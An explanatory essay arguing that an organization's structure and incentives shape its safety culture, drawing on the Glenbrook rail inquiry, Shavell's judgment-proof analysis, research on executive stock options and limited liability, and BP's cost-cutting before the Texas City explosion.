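# Incentives and organizational structure as causes of safety failures

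## The claim that structure produces safety culture

Safety culture is a group's shared practices and values that affect safety, such as whether fitters report a worn part, whether their supervisor thanks or scolds them for it, and which risks a whole shift has come to regard as normal. Inquiries into industrial accidents often blame a poor safety culture and call for a better one, and organizations usually respond with training, campaigns and statements of values. A rival view holds that people's attitudes to safety come mostly from the formal structure of their organization: its pay, targets, budgets, staffing, reporting lines, and rules about who may decide what. If that is right, an organization that wants safer attitudes should change its structure first, and urging people to be safer will achieve little until it does.

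### What people mean by safety culture

*Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) reports that a search of newspaper and scholarly databases back to 1945 found no use of the term "safety culture" before 1980. The term entered the professional literature in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1991 the agency defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organizations and individuals that gives nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants.

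Under this definition, somebody still has to judge how significant a particular leak or odd reading is, which is the hard part. The standard is also so high that most businesses have no safety culture in the agency's sense, since a business that put safety above everything else would probably stop trading. Yet people who quote the definition also talk about good and bad safety cultures, as if every organization had one. The broader definition above, in terms of practices and values, allows for bad ones.

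Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified three conceptions of safety culture. One treats culture as an attitude that causes behavior. Researchers who hold this view survey individuals about their beliefs, add up the answers, and look for a link with accidents. Silbey objects that they often don't specify how attitudes lead to accidents, and that they direct attention to the workers with the least authority. Her example is the oil company BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. BP named worker fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel asked why the workers were tired, and found that managers relied on routine overtime to meet production needs instead of hiring more people. Questionnaires can also miss the danger. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) describes a study by the Norwegian researcher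 Stian Antonsen of an offshore platform where survey scores were rather good shortly before a near-catastrophe.

Another conception treats culture as something an organization can engineer. It comes largely from research on "high-reliability organizations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to run dangerous operations with few accidents. The approach calls for backup systems, decisions made on the spot, heavy training and constant attention to small failures. Silbey doubts that these measures work as well as claimed. She relies on Scott Sagan's archival study of American nuclear weapons, which found that backups can create new hazards. The bomber that crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968 was flying with four nuclear bombs because planners wanted redundancy. Sagan also found that rival military groups kept near misses to themselves, which is hard to reconcile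 with the idea that the organization learns as a whole.

Silbey favors the view that culture emerges from what people do day by day and how they interpret it, and that nobody can engineer it to a specified result. Staff have to treat most odd signals as instances of something familiar, or no work would get done, but the same habit hides the rare signal that matters. She criticizes nearly all writing that promotes safety culture for not mentioning power, conflicting interests or inequality, even though senior staff often don't have to listen to the people who know about a hazard.

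### From outside pressure to values

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, gives the fullest statement of the structural claim. *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”* (Hopkins, 2018) defines culture as the collective practices of a group, "the way we do things around here". The phrase implies a norm as well as a habit. In some companies, holding the handrail on the way downstairs is part of the culture, because a colleague will say something if you don't. Signs on Hopkins's campus tell cyclists to dismount, but no cyclist does and nothing happens to them, so dismounting is not part of the university's culture, even if its authorities may want it to be.

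He puts practices ahead of values because managers can change what people do at work but not what they care about. In this he follows the organizational anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who thought it nearly impossible to change adults' values according to a plan, but saw that practices depend on structures and systems and change fairly predictably when those do.

The causal chain begins outside the organization, when regulators, courts, shareholders, customers or the press put pressure on its leaders over certain outcomes. The leaders make those outcomes a priority and build a structure to achieve them. They measure results, put staff in charge of them, reward people who deliver and penalize people who don't. Employees then develop shared ways of meeting these requirements. Their values change last, because people dislike acting one way and believing another (cognitive dissonance), and when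 the structure keeps their behavior fixed, they change their beliefs to match.

Hopkins illustrates most of these links. Many chief executives of global companies now profess a passionate commitment to safety, though their predecessors a couple of generations ago apparently did not. He doubts that executives have become morally better and thinks it more likely that the outside world has become less forgiving of accidents. He uses BP again to illustrate the link from structure to practice. After its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the company gave local safety managers a reporting line that bypassed the heads of their business units. He uses seat belts to illustrate the link from practice to values. Few drivers wore them until governments made them compulsory and fined people who didn't. Drivers then started wearing them and later came to think it was a good idea.

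He also thinks the process can be fast. When Shell ordered vessels from a Korean shipyard with a high death rate, it insisted that the yard dismiss the responsible manager whenever a worker died. The yard did so, and Hopkins says safety improved dramatically.

These illustrations would not persuade a determined skeptic. Drivers may have changed their minds about seat belts partly because they learned that belts save lives. The shipyard story includes no accident figures, and the threat of dismissal gives a manager a reason to hide near misses as well as a reason to prevent deaths. The examples do show that each link is possible, and that "culture" need not be as slow to change or as deeply rooted as consultants describe.

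### Why "culture" should prompt another question

Suppose an investigator concludes that a refinery had a "culture of casual compliance", a phrase people used about Texas City. This description is useful because it groups many separate acts of ignoring procedures and prompts the investigator to ask why people ignored them. The reasons might be things a manager can address, such as a bonus that rewarded shortcuts, too few supervisors, or procedures so badly written that nobody could follow them.

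Hopkins thinks "safety culture" does harm when it is used as an explanation. If investigators accept that workers broke the rules because of the culture, they look no further and can only blame the people who had the culture. He makes one exception. A new worker who is mocked by the crew for reaching for a safety harness will probably leave it off next time, and the crew's culture does explain that worker's behavior. The exception matters because it concedes that culture can affect what individuals do, at least in the short run, which leaves room for practices that outlast the arrangements that first produced them.

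Hopkins's best example of a culture program that ignored structure also comes from Texas City. In a talk also titled *The use and abuse of culture*, Hopkins (2018) describes workshops that BP ran a few months before the explosion to teach staff to notice weak signals of danger. The staff became good at it and began sending in reports, but BP had set aside no extra resources to deal with them. As a result, nothing happened, and people quickly lost faith in the exercise.

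### Punctuality on the Sydney railways

Hopkins's most detailed case concerns a culture of punctuality. Railway managers around Sydney expected trains to run within three minutes of schedule, and they monitored each driver's performance closely. One driver described the questioning that followed a late arrival: "You lost time, son? Where? Speak up, speak clearly." If the answer did not satisfy the supervisor, a more senior manager took over, and in extreme cases the driver was fined or suspended for a day. Top management received the figures twice a day, after each peak period. Many employees worked solely on keeping the trains on time.

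Such an apparatus becomes a culture through the incentives it creates. A driver who expects to be interrogated about a delay has a reason to make up lost time, and a supervisor whose figures will reach a senior manager by lunchtime has a reason to interrogate the driver. After a few years, everyone sees a stationary train first as a delay.

All this came to light after a commuter train ran into the back of the Indian Pacific, a long-distance tourist train, near Glenbrook in the Blue Mountains at 8:22 on the morning of 2 December 1999, killing seven passengers. McInerney (2000), the judge who led the inquiry, reconstructed the sequence in *Special Commission of Inquiry Into the Glenbrook Rail Accident Interim Report*. An electrical fault had turned two successive signals red. The Indian Pacific crept past the first with permission and stopped at the second, where a crewman tried to telephone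 the signaller but could not get through. The signaller had no display covering that stretch of line and believed the train was long gone. Meanwhile, the train controller, anxious to avoid unnecessary delay, told the commuter train's driver that the first signal was "only an auto, so just trip past it". The signaller then authorized the driver to pass it without checking where the Indian Pacific was.

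McInerney listed 23 causes and contributing factors. One was a culture of on-time running, which led the controller and the signaller to give too little weight to the failure of the system for keeping trains apart. The others included the missing display, poor training, and a rule that did not adequately cover a second train arriving at the same failed signal.

Hopkins gets one detail wrong when he says in his talk that the driver was speeding to make up time. McInerney found that the driver believed the track ahead was clear, and put his speed at about 50 kilometres per hour on a stretch where, according to the guard, trains could do 65. That was faster than the "extreme caution" the rules required after a red signal, but the driver had relied on what the controller and signaller told him. This crash is therefore better explained by the pressure for punctuality in the control room and the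 signal box than by the discipline of late drivers, which Hopkins describes most vividly.

Several findings in *Special Commission of Inquiry Into the Glenbrook Rail Accident Final Report* (McInerney, 2001) fit the structural claim well. Supervisors visited the signal boxes only at peak hours and checked only punctuality, and with one possible exception they did not know how to operate the boxes. Staff in the Sydney control room graded incidents by their effect on the timetable. When one driver reported a defective signal and an electrician found nothing wrong with it, the railway charged the driver with making a mischievous report. McInerney also accepted that an earlier culture of safe working had broken down when the government split the railway into separate agencies, which scattered the expertise of a central safety section.

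But McInerney did not draw Hopkins's conclusion. He described safety culture mainly in terms of shared beliefs, and thought that press and public criticism of late trains had filtered down through the ranks. He expected attitudes to take at least three to five years to change. Hopkins has heard similar estimates from consultants and calls them nonsense.

The inquiry also describes a case that is awkward for Hopkins. During the 2000 Olympic Games, the same workforce ran the network with minimal disruption. McInerney called this a "temporary culture shift" and credited the staff's own determination under international scrutiny more than anything management did. If McInerney was right, outside pressure affected the workers directly, without passing through the leaders and structures that Hopkins places in between. The case against Hopkins would be weaker if the railway also changed its rosters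 and supervision for the Games, which it may well have done to handle the expected crowds.

Hopkins says that the railway's culture of punctuality *consisted of* practices such as monitoring drivers and reporting figures to management, but he also says that these practices *produced* the culture. If the same activities count as both cause and effect, the claim is true by definition and no evidence could test it. Defining structure and culture separately makes the claim testable. Structure is the formal arrangements, such as what managers measure, whom they can punish, and how many people they employ to do this. Culture is how staff such as signallers behave when nobody is watching.

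### The claim in the English health service

The argument now has advocates in healthcare as well as in railways and oil. In the essay *Culture follows structure*, Baker (2026), a former Chief Inspector of Hospitals who chairs the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, complains that thirty years of patient safety inquiries in England's National Health Service have called for cultural change, yet the same failures keep recurring. Culture, he writes, is "an emergent property of the structural conditions in which people work". By this he means who is responsible for what, how the organization handles risks and protects learning, and which behaviors it rewards or punishes in practice. On this view, staff who keep quiet about hazards are adapting rationally to their surroundings, and we can infer little about their character from their silence.

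His remedy is a safety management system of the kind that aviation regulators require of airlines. It has four elements:

- a safety policy that names the senior people accountable;
- risk management, to find hazards before they hurt anyone;
- assurance, to check honestly whether the controls work;
- promotion of learning and honest reporting.

Baker thinks the health service relies on promotion to do what the other three should do. Hospitals tell staff to speak up but do not consistently act on what staff say, as happened with BP's workshops at Texas City.

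Baker draws on his visits to hundreds of NHS organizations as an inspector. He reports that the ones with the strongest safety cultures had clear accountability, leaders who asked hard questions, and staff who believed that raising a concern would make a difference. He calls all of these structural features. Clear accountability is one, but a belief that speaking up is worthwhile is a clear example of culture, so part of his observation is circular. Baker and Silbey also mean different things by "emergent". Silbey uses the word to deny that anyone can engineer culture, while Baker thinks that culture tends to follow if you engineer the conditions.

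### Three versions of the claim

"Structure produces culture" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The strongest version of the claim is that structure is the *only* cause of safety culture, and Hopkins sometimes sounds as if he believes this. In his talk he tells managers that if they get the structure right and resource it properly, "you'll get the culture you want", and the abstract of his book *Organising for Safety* describes structure as the "real source" of culture. But the book's first page, quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, says only that structure determines culture "to a large extent". He also accepts that some practices arise without being designed. If a site's rules require both hard hats and harnesses but workers wear only the hard hats, then management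 probably created the habit of wearing hard hats and the crew created the habit of skipping harnesses. One solid counterexample would refute the only-cause version, such as two crews with the same pay, targets, staffing and supervision whose safety habits stayed different, or a lasting change in habits with no change in formal arrangements. The Olympic episode is a candidate, though it was short-lived.

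A more modest version of the claim is that structure is a larger cause than culture. This is a comparison, so no single case can settle it. It would count against the claim if workplaces with similar incentives and staffing had accident rates almost as varied as workplaces in general, and if differences in shared values, measured beforehand, predicted which ones did well. It would also count against the claim if persuasion programs that left the formal arrangements alone reduced accidents more than changes to pay, staffing or reporting lines did. Evidence of either kind is hard to get because leaders who care about safety tend to change the arrangements and urge safety at the same time, so their effects are difficult to separate. And if questionnaires measure culture as badly as Antonsen's platform suggests, culture will look like a weaker cause than it is.

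The last version of the claim is that structure is the cause managers can *most readily change*. This could be true even if culture had a larger effect on safety. Age may raise a patient's blood pressure more than salt does, but the doctor can only do something about the salt. Hofstede's point about values and practices directly supports this version. The Korean shipyard and the failed workshops do too, though each is only a single case. Evidence against it would show that staff routinely worked around structural changes or leaders quietly reversed them, while persuasion campaigns permanently changed practice at a similar cost.

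Hopkins himself says that leaders build the structures that outside pressure pushes them to build, so a chief executive whose shareholders want output may not be free to relax a production target, even if he understands how it affects safety. In that case, only those applying the pressure can easily change the structure. Baker seems to recognize this, since he addresses his main demand to the people who write the rules for hospitals and asks them to make a safety management system compulsory.

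## How stock options and limited liability reward rare catastrophic risks

In Hopkins's account, outside pressure on leaders comes before any of the structures that shape a culture. Part of that pressure is financial, and it can be calculated because company law and pay contracts set what owners and top executives receive under every possible outcome, including the company's destruction. Under two common arrangements, stock options and limited liability, those amounts stop falling once the outcome is bad enough. Owners and executives can then gain from a gamble that leaves everyone, taken together, much worse off.

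### Payoffs with a floor

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price agreed today, called the strike price. If the share ends up above the strike price, the holder buys it cheaply and keeps the difference. If it ends up below, the holder does nothing and loses nothing. Treat the whole company as a single share with value V, and call the strike price K. The option then pays

max(V − K, 0),

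which means V − K or zero, whichever is larger. The shareholders' position has the same shape. Limited liability is the rule that they can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the company does. If the company's debts and liabilities come to D, their stake is worth

max(V − D, 0).

D includes any compensation the company owes to people it has injured. An accident can push D far above V, but the shareholders' stake cannot go below zero.

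Stock options and limited liability both create convex payoffs, which rise with a company's value but stop falling once that value drops below a certain level. Greater variability therefore raises their expected value. If a company is certain to be worth 100, an option with a strike price of 100 pays nothing. If the company is instead equally likely to be worth 80 or 120, its average value is still 100, but the option now pays 20 half the time, or 10 on average. If the company owes 90, the same change raises the average value of the shareholders' stake from 10 to 15. The extra 5 comes from the creditors, who lose 10 if the company is worth 80.

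In finance research, vega is how much an executive's equity wealth changes when the share price becomes more volatile, and delta is how much it changes when the price rises or falls. Ordinary shares in a healthy company have high delta and almost no vega, while options have both.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed how a limit on losses like the one shareholders have affects safety. He calls anyone who cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause "judgment proof." Someone with $30,000 will treat a court judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

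In his model, x is the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and h is the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, so the firm should add precautions until the last dollar spent prevents only a dollar of expected harm. But a firm whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimizes x + p(x)y. It therefore takes less care than is best for society, and its care falls further as its assets shrink.

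Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Suppose an accident would do $2 billion of damage, and better operator training would cut the chance of one by one in a thousand. The training is worth $2 million to society but only $100,000 to the utility, so the utility will not buy it if it costs $500,000. The utility may also build a nuclear plant when a coal plant would be better, since it bears so little of the extra risk. Regulating the nuclear plant's safety does not remove this distortion in the choice of plant.

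The problem is milder where the law holds firms liable only for negligence. A firm that takes the care a court would require then owes nothing, which can be reason enough to take that care even if the firm could never pay for a full-scale accident. This depends on courts knowing what proper care is and being able to check whether the firm took it.

Firms in this position also have little reason to insure themselves. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that other people would otherwise bear.

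### A worked example

A company worth 100, with no debts, can choose between two projects. The safe one is certain to make it worth 110. The risky one has a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of ruining the company, which would leave it worth nothing and do 1,000 of damage to people outside it. The manager holds options with a strike price of 100. The average results are as follows.

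| | Safe project | Risky project, success worth 120 | Risky project, success worth 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, per unit of option share | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| Shareholders | 110 | 108 | 117 |
| Everyone, including outsiders | 110 | 8 | 17 |

"Per unit of option share" means that a manager with options over 1 percent of the company gets 1 percent of the figure shown.

When success is worth 120, the manager wants the gamble but the shareholders do not, so an alert board would have good reason to change the manager's pay. When success is worth 130, the board has no such reason, because the shareholders want the gamble too. Only people outside the company would object, and neither calculation includes their losses. The shareholders would get 117 on average whether ruin cost outsiders 1,000 or 1 million.

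A personal penalty for ruin could restore the manager's safe choice. In the 120 case, the risky project is worth 18 minus a tenth of the penalty to the manager, and the safe one is worth 10, so the manager prefers the safe project only if the penalty exceeds 80 per unit of option share. If the company is worth $100 million and the manager has options over 1 percent of it, the penalty must exceed $800,000, which is four times the $200,000 that those options can pay at most.

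This ratio gets larger as the disaster gets rarer, because the penalty has to equal the manager's average gain divided by the probability of ruin. If the chance of ruin falls to 1 percent and success is worth only 112, the manager's options pay 11.88 on average against 10, and the penalty needed is 188, almost sixteen times the best possible payout. Shareholders also want the gamble at a lower reward. Success has to be worth more than only about 111, compared with about 122 when the chance of ruin is 10 percent.

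### Managers who dislike risk

The example assumes that the manager cares only about average outcomes. Most people also care about risk, and executives have particular reason to. A typical shareholder can own shares in many companies, but an executive's salary, reputation and savings may all depend on one. Lambert, Larcker and Verrecchia pointed out in 1991 that options can make an executive more cautious. An option swings in value more than the underlying share, so it increases the executive's dependence on the company.

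A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the manager values money by its square root, so that the first million matters more than the second. With a strike price of 100, the manager still gambles (0.9 × √20 is about 4.0, against √10, about 3.2). With a strike price of 50, the safe project pays 60 for certain, and the risky one has a 90% chance of paying 70 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 63, but the manager now prefers the safe project (√60 is about 7.7, against 0.9 × √70, about 7.5). Options already well above their strike price behave much like ordinary shares, and their holder has a lot to lose. So we cannot tell from theory alone whether options make executives bolder.

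The fact that companies that grant many options tend to be risky is also weak evidence that options encourage risk-taking, since risky companies may choose to pay that way. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, avoided this problem by studying companies whose workers had already handled an industrial chemical when scientists discovered that it causes cancer. These companies suddenly face possible large lawsuits and costly regulation, and their executives have to respond while holding whatever stock options they already have.

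Executives with high vega did less to reduce their companies' risk. They paid down less debt, saved less cash, and were less inclined to diversify by buying other businesses. Share prices became more volatile at exposed companies generally, and the increase was about 50 percent larger where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher. An earlier draft, Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2011), *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk-Taking*, also partly supports the objection. Executives with high delta reduced risk more, as did those whose options had strike prices well below the share price. On balance, though, options made executives less inclined to reduce risk.

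The study by Gormley and colleagues is probably the best evidence that convex pay changes what executives do, but they measured financial choices. A chief executive can protect a company from lawsuits by holding more cash without making workers any safer.

### Option pay and broken rules

In *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) studied how chief executives' risk-taking incentives affect employees. They combined data on the pay of American chief executives with records of penalties above $5,000 for workplace violations, which range from safety breaches to breaches of wage law. Their sample covers 1,916 companies between 2000 and 2018, with 17,831 firm-years (one company in one year). They compared each company with itself over time and controlled for delta, cash pay, company size and many other factors. When the chief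 executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, a company had 6.7 percent more violations and 5.5 percent higher penalties. Delta had no detectable effect.

The effect is small. The average company had 0.4 violations a year, so a 6.7 percent increase is about one more violation per company every 37 years. This estimate is rough because Chircop and colleagues calculated the percentage by dividing a change in the logarithm of the count by the average logarithm.

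Chircop and colleagues also found signs of two ways that executives' options could lead to safety violations, through lower spending on safety and through heavier workloads. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers used unusual cuts in overheads per employee as a substitute, which they admit is imperfect. They inferred heavier workloads from large layoffs and from output per employee. High vega was associated with more violations mainly at companies that had made such cuts or increased workloads. The workload finding is at least consistent with the routine overtime that investigators found at BP's Texas City refinery.

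The sample leaves out many of the businesses that could cause a catastrophe. Chircop and colleagues excluded utilities because regulation affects their risk-taking. They also excluded construction and mining, which includes oil and gas extraction under the industry codes, because accidents there differ in severity. The sample does include refineries and chemical plants, but most violations at any company are much less serious than an explosion.

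To test whether vega was the cause, Chircop and colleagues used a change in American accounting rules. From 2005, companies had to deduct the cost of stock options from their reported profits, and many responded by granting fewer. They compared the third of companies that had relied most on options with the third that had relied least, before the change (2002 to 2004) and after it (2006 to 2008). Violations and penalties fell in the first group relative to the second.

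Gormley and colleagues are skeptical of studies that rely on this rule. Companies had debated it for years, and more than a hundred had voluntarily adopted the new treatment as early as 2002. The rule also applied to every company at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing companies that used options heavily with those that used them lightly partly addresses this second objection. On the first objection, Chircop and colleagues report no sign that violations changed in anticipation of the rule.

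Other research on the 2005 change is mixed. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu found little evidence that companies invested or borrowed more cautiously after cutting back on options. Bakke and colleagues found that oil and gas companies hedged more against price swings. Perhaps an executive can restore a maintenance budget more easily than redirect a research program, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

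Environmental law-breaking is closer to the kind of disaster at issue here. *Executive Compensation and Misconduct* (Minor 2016) starts from a model in which a chief executive chooses between a safer and a riskier strategy, and only the executive knows how bad a failure of the riskier one would be. The executive rejects any strategy whose worst case falls below a threshold. That threshold is lower when more of the executive's equity pay comes as options, because shares lose value in a failure while options only drop to zero. The model therefore predicts that a larger share of options will make failures both more frequent and more damaging.

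Dylan Minor, then at Harvard Business School, studied how chief executives' pay related to environmental violations at about 1,500 of the largest American public companies from 1996 to 2006. For each year, he calculated options as a fraction of the total value of options and shares granted to the chief executive. Companies broke at least one environmental law in about 15 percent of years. A change from all shares to all options raised the odds of a violation the following year by 65 percent in one statistical model and 42 percent in another. Among companies that broke the law, the same change was associated with fines 84 to 100 percent larger.

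These results came mainly from the largest cases. The odds roughly tripled for the top quarter of fines, but Minor found no effect for the bottom quarter. This fits the idea that options reward executives for risking rare, serious failures. The result for large fines also held when he compared the same executive at the same company over time, so it doesn't seem to come only from reckless companies hiring reckless people. But the estimates are for a move from no options to nothing but options, which is a much bigger change than most boards would consider, since the average executive in the sample already got about three-quarters of equity pay in options. The average fine was also only $223,000, so few of the violations were disasters.

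Vega itself did not predict environmental violations in Minor's data. He suggests this is because investors can't see a skipped pipeline inspection, so it does not make the share price more volatile. That is plausible, but Chircop and colleagues found that vega did predict workplace violations, and that violations were followed by more volatile share prices. Both studies link option-heavy pay to more law-breaking, but they differ on which feature of that pay matters, which is a reason to put less weight on the exact figures in either.

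Minor also discusses BP's 2006 oil spill at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, which investigators traced to poorly maintained pipes. Prosecutors estimated that lax safety standards had saved BP $9.6 million. By Minor's count, the spill cost BP at least $605 million. On those figures, the lax standards paid off financially only if they raised the chance of a spill by less than about 1.6 percentage points. BP could afford the bill, so limited liability doesn't explain the neglect. Executive pay might explain it, as might the annual profit targets BP set for its senior managers.

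### When owners have less to lose

The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* provides a fairly direct test of limited liability. Companies often own their factories through subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies. If a subsidiary can't pay to clean up its own pollution, the government may try to collect from the parent. Before the decision, some federal courts allowed this whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court limited it to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant.

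*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the regions where the law changed with plants in regions that already had the narrower rule. Over the next five years, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic pollution onto the ground. Their output did not rise, but they invested less in cleaner production processes and made 15 to 17 percent fewer such improvements.

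The increase came mostly from financially weak subsidiaries, as Shavell's argument predicts, because a parent's limited liability only matters if the subsidiary runs out of money. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives had high vega. So convex pay and limited liability seem to reinforce each other, much as they do in the column of the worked example where success is worth 130.

The chemical company Lyondell faced $4.8 billion in federal cleanup claims, filed for bankruptcy, and paid only a fraction of the claims.

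Companies can also arrange to have less to lose. In the chemical industry, each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is only a correlation, and companies may put their dirtiest plants into separate subsidiaries without running them any worse. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed American oil and gas wells as they changed hands. Low-earning wells were especially likely to go to firms with low revenues. After a sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them, which leaves a risk of pollution. A firm that expects to go bankrupt before it has to pay for plugging can afford to pay more for an old well than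 a firm that expects to survive.

### Pay that falls after a disaster

Companies can try to expose executives to losses by changing how they pay them. One way is deferral, which means holding back pay for several years and releasing it only if nothing has gone wrong. It is most useful when damage takes time to show. In the earlier example where success is worth 120, a manager who can cash in the options before a neglected pipe bursts will collect 20 for certain. If the manager has to wait until the outcome is known, the average drops to 18, which is still more than the 10 from the safe project. Deferring the options can't reduce the average any further, because ruin makes them worthless anyway. To make the safe project the better choice for the manager, the company also has to hold back pay that would otherwise have survived the ruin, such as salary or cash bonuses. In this example, it has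 to hold back more than 80 of that pay per unit of option share.

Clawback lets the company recover pay it has already handed over. The sums work out the same, except that the manager may have spent the money and the company usually has to show grounds for demanding it back.

Debt-like pay, which researchers call inside debt, is money that the company owes to its executives, mostly pensions and deferred salary. The manager gets the full amount if the company survives, little or nothing if it fails, and no more if it does brilliantly. This gives the manager a lender's view of risk. In the example, a 10 percent chance of ruin takes an average of 8 from a pension of 80 per unit of option share, which cancels the 8 that the manager gains from gambling with the options. *Executive compensation and environmental performance*, by Benlemlih, Li and Assaf, found that American companies whose chief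 executives held more inside debt used water, energy and materials better and did more to cut emissions. That is encouraging, though these outcomes are different from preventing disasters. Paying bonuses for environmental targets looks less promising. *Rewarding Green Goals*, by Loaiza and Probst (2026), found no significant effect on greenhouse gas emissions and noted that such bonuses were usually a small part of total pay.

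All three arrangements have the same weakness when the harm exceeds the company's value. An executive can lose deferred pay, past bonuses and a pension, but nothing more, and beyond that point is judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, just as the company is. The executive loses the same amount whether the ruined company did 100 of damage or 1,000. The arrangements can therefore give executives a reason to avoid bankruptcy, but not a reason to limit the damage a bankruptcy does to other people.

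Shareholders would vote for a clawback when success is worth 120, because they want a cautious manager, but when it is worth 130 they want the gamble. If a law forced penalties on executives, Minor argues, the board could offset them by granting more options. In the 130 case, it takes a penalty of $1.7 million to deter a manager who has options over 1 percent of a $100 million company. If the board doubles the options, the penalty must rise above $3.4 million to deter the manager. Minor accepts that a severe enough penalty would still work.

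His evidence comes from accounting scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made executives more accountable for false accounts, but he found no drop afterward in the corrections to company accounts that led to official investigations. He did find a drop after the 2005 rule that made options more expensive to grant. This support is weak because his data begin only two years before the 2002 law, and he compared earlier years with later ones without a control group of unaffected companies.

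### Compulsory insurance

Insurance acts on the company itself and adds an insurer who has to pay for the damage. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the activity becomes five times as expensive and the person may sensibly give it up. The person also gains more from taking care, provided the insurer can observe it. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $100 without insurance, but takes $500 off the premium with it.

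In the worked example, a fair premium for 1,000 of cover against a 10 percent chance of ruin would be 100, which is as much as the company is worth. That rules out the risky project, but only if the insurer knows which project the company has chosen. If the premium is the same either way, the company will pay it and then choose the risky project, as before.

Shavell shows that insurance can make matters worse when insurers can't observe how careful a firm is. A fully insured firm has nothing at stake, and a partly insured one has less at stake than it would without insurance, partly because it has spent some of its assets on the premium. In that case it may be better to require firms to hold a minimum amount of their own assets. This rule doesn't weaken any firm's incentive to be careful, but it shuts out small firms whose work is worth more than the harm they are expected to cause, so Shavell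 finds that the best minimum is always less than the full harm.

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based each premium on the driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the environmental record of small firms improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This is good evidence that small drillers had been taking risks they could not pay for, and that insurance can correct the problem.

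Texas had advantages that would be missing for a rare catastrophe. A leaking well can cost more than a small driller owns, but an insurer can easily cover it, and enough wells have leaked for insurers to work out a sensible premium. For an accident that has never happened, the insurer has no claims record and may not know which precautions to ask about. Insurers also have limited liability. If the harm would exceed the insurer's capital, victims bear the excess, so neither the insurer nor the company it covers has a financial reason to prevent that part of the loss.

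Shavell also considers measures that don't depend on anyone's ability to pay. A regulator can require a safety system before a plant opens, and the threat of prison can deter managers even if their company is bankrupt. However, prison is costly to society, and the regulator has to know what to require. Even a plant that meets every requirement may be too dangerous to be worth building, and its owners may build it anyway because they pay for the safety system but not for the remaining risk.

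## Bonuses and safety measures in oil companies

Stock options mainly concern top executives. People several levels below them usually decide whether a refinery repairs a valve this year or next. They work to a budget and annual targets, and earn a bonus for meeting them. The best evidence on how such targets affect safety comes from BP, because two inquiries examined its refineries after the explosion at Texas City in March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the causes of the accident. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up at the agency's urging, examined how the company managed safety at all five of its American refineries.

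### How a target reached the plant

Every year BP's chief executive, John Browne, took a plan to the board of directors, and managers passed its goals down the company through performance contracts. According to the review panel, executives and group managers generally each agreed a contract with their immediate superior. The contract listed the results they had to deliver that year, and their bonus depended partly on those results. In the refineries, the contracts typically went as far down as the superintendents, two levels below the plant manager. Everyone at a refinery was also in a bonus scheme, the Variable Pay Plan, which typically paid hourly workers about 6 percent of base pay and had a target of 40 percent for the plant manager.

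The two inquiries give different figures for how much performance contracts and bonuses depended on safety. The Chemical Safety Board found that health, safety and environmental measures typically made up less than 20 percent of a performance contract. In the Variable Pay Plan at Texas City, cost cutting counted for 50 percent of the bonus and safety for 10 percent. The panel puts safety at about 30 percent of both, perhaps because it worked in 2006 and covered five refineries. More importantly, they agree that just before the explosion neither the contracts nor the bonus plan had a target for process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and major releases). In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the Texas City bonus was the rate of recordable injuries, a standard American statistic that leaves out deaths.

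BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. Browne wanted business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001, and the head of refining and marketing told refining executives to treat this as a directive. One refinery leader thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make all of it. Texas City cut its costs by nearly 25 percent within a year. Its managers cut inspectors, maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills, and reduced capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45 percent.

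In 2002 BP's analysts concluded that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". Senior refining executives still called for further savings that autumn, and late in 2004 they ordered a 25 percent cut for 2005. The plant manager persuaded them to restore some of the money, but less than half.

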